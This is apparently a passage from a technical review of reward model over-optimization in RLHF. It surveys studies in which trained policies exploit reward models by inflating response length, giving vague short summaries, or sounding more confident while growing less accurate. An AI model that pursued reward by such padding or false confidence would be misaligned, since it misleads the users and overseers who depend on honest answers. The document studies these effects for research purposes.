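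All those reward models had 7 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known study of reward model size. Over-optimization occurs when further training against a reward model keeps raising the score it gives while true quality falls. To measure quality cheaply, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model.

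Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting model. The gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The first term describes the early gain and the second the later decline. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every reward model, while b fell smoothly as reward models grew. The gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so a modest drop in b delays the decline considerably. With a at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20. (These values of a and b are only for illustration.)

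Larger reward models thus withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues measured this with gold scores, not response lengths. They discuss length as an example of what can go wrong. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that this holds at any length, and a policy will then make its answers longer than is useful. They also report seeing very long answers where short ones would have been better, but in other experiments.

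The result is also harder to read as evidence about length because the gold model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, may itself favour long responses. If it does, a policy that becomes wordier gets a higher gold score, which the experiment counts as an improvement. At most, the experiment shows that larger reward models make fewer errors relative to their labels. That is consistent with less excess length dependence in larger models, but the experiment does not test whether the labels themselves favour length.

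Gao and colleagues also found that training a 12-million-parameter reward model on more pairs raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They couldn't fit the effect of data as cleanly as the effect of size, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

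### Summaries that doubled in length

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) recorded response length in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5 models from scratch at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each size, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. On Reddit summaries, the reward models' average accuracy rose from 65.8% at the smallest size to 71.4% at the largest.

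The study mainly tested whether averaging several reward models prevents a policy from exploiting the errors of any one of them. When it averaged five 770-million-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs, the policy's summaries still doubled in length during reinforcement learning. In the preference data, chosen summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and both were much shorter than the summaries the policy wrote by the end of training. Policies trained against the individual reward models also wrote longer summaries.

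Averaging reward models removes errors that differ between them. Responses still grew longer with averaging, so random variation between reward models can't be the main cause. The cause could be the preference data or the limited capacity that all five models shared. Only a comparison of lengths across reward model sizes could separate these two explanations, and Eisenstein and colleagues plotted length changes only for the 770-million-parameter reward models.

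In another task, the reward model scored whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Summaries quickly became shorter and left out numbers, since a short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The same policy model can therefore move toward long or short responses depending on what the reward model learned to score.

The study does contain some evidence about reward model size. Eisenstein and colleagues used a much larger T5 reward model to evaluate the trained policies. When they averaged reward models from different pretraining runs, its scores showed over-optimization only with the smallest reward models. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as those models and could have shared their bias toward long summaries. Evaluation with a separate language model that wasn't trained on those data showed more over-optimization.

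### What a larger reward model might change

WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter reward model chose shorter responses than its 7-billion-parameter one from the same 256 candidates. But picking the best of 256 responses can't move a policy far from the starting model, because the KL divergence between them is at most log 256 − 255/256, or about 4.5. Reinforcement learning often moves the policy much further, so that it produces responses the starting model would almost never write.

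A calculation suggests what to expect if a larger reward model judges quality better but gives length the same weight. Return to the example in which the reward is length + c · quality, with both measured in standard deviations, and c rises from 0.5 to 2. The best policy increases average length by 1/β and average quality by c/β. If the developer keeps β fixed, the larger model's responses grow exactly as much as the smaller one's. If the developer instead stops both policies at the same KL divergence, more of the movement goes into quality:

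| Growth at a KL divergence of 2 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in standard deviations | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.89 | 1.79 |

The growth in length halves even though the reward model's preference for length hasn't changed. So a larger reward model could make responses less wordy without being less biased, depending on how the developer limited training.

### Limiting extreme scores

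Recent work has tried to correct reward models at a single size. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap between chosen and rejected responses widens. They found that training increases the spread in the magnitudes of the internal vectors from which a reward model computes its scores, and they attribute over-optimization to this spread. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, discourages extreme scores by adding a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero.

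When Hong and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy, responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%, even though the method doesn't explicitly account for response length. They trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

This is good evidence that changing how the reward model is trained can greatly reduce wordiness without adding parameters. But the reward model may not have become less biased toward length. If the regularized scores were just smaller and the KL penalty stayed the same, the policy would have moved less in every direction, including toward longer responses. The higher win rate suggests that something else improved too, since restraining the policy probably wouldn't help that much unless the original run had moved it too far.

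### Making scores independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, target length directly. Their causal reward model is supposed to give a response the same score it would have received at another length. Testing that exactly would require rewritten responses, which they consider very hard to produce. Instead they sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty for differences between the bins' score distributions:

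loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · sum of differences between bins.

The "unconditional" version aims for the same distribution of scores at every length, which has the same drawback as a zero-correlation target. The "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Longer responses can then score higher overall if raters chose them more often, but length should make no difference within either group.

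Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and used PPO to train policies from the same model. In their plots of win rate against response length, both versions of their method outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also had reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt, and a larger λ moved shorter responses up the ranking. They report the results only as charts. A ranking that favours shorter responses could indicate either less bias or a new bias toward brevity.

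They also argue that more data and more capacity can reduce some of a reward model's error, but not the part that comes from misleading patterns in the data, such as raters' liking for long responses. This is the persistence argument again, and it holds for a preference in the labels but not for excess length dependence. Their length experiments use only one model size and so don't test this claim.

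### A shorter but overconfident policy

Correcting for length can also create a different problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The experiment subtracted a penalty for length,

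reward = reward model score − λ · tokens / 100,

with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each value.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, but the policy also became more confident while getting more TriviaQA questions wrong. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

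The study's explanation is that optimization shifted from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so under a length penalty, dropping phrases that express doubt raises the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. That fits the rise in confidence, but accuracy could also have fallen because the policy, penalized for length, worked through less of each question before answering.

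The study also proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can establish whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, but changing the starting policy changes the outcome. The study recommends using the corrected reward model to train a policy or select responses, then checking for confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length. None of the 30 published corrections it surveyed came with all of this evidence.

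The same caution applies to a larger reward model with a weaker length preference, though the proof concerns deliberate corrections. If longer responses earn less extra reward, training will push the policy toward other ways of raising its reward. If the larger model also judges quality better, one of those ways may be to write better responses.

### Why response length is an imperfect measure

Response length after training depends on much more than the reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, which all used the same reward model, responses averaged 230 tokens under standard PPO and 120 when the KL penalty was three times as large. Rescaling the rewards during training brought the average to 128, and leaving long responses out of the updates brought it to 127. A difference in response length between two runs therefore doesn't show that their reward models differ in bias.

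The effect of the KL penalty isn't consistent either. On RLCD, tripling it left responses at 97 tokens, compared with 94 under the standard setting.

Length limits can hide differences between reward models. On Stack, where responses began near the limit, they averaged 257 tokens after training with the original reward model, whose correlation with length was 0.55, and 256 tokens with the random pairing model, whose correlation was 0.37.

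The choice of algorithm also matters. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so the two aren't comparable at equal KL divergence. Methods such as DPO add their own connection between reward and length, and Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length in these methods didn't prevent over-optimization and might have made it worse.

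Some growth in length is an improvement. The starting model for RLCD wrote answers of 59 tokens on average, and an unbiased reward model might well score longer ones higher. To isolate the effect of reward model size, researchers would need to train the same starting policy against reward models of several sizes, using the same algorithm and length limit. They would then need to compare response length and human-judged quality at several levels of KL divergence.
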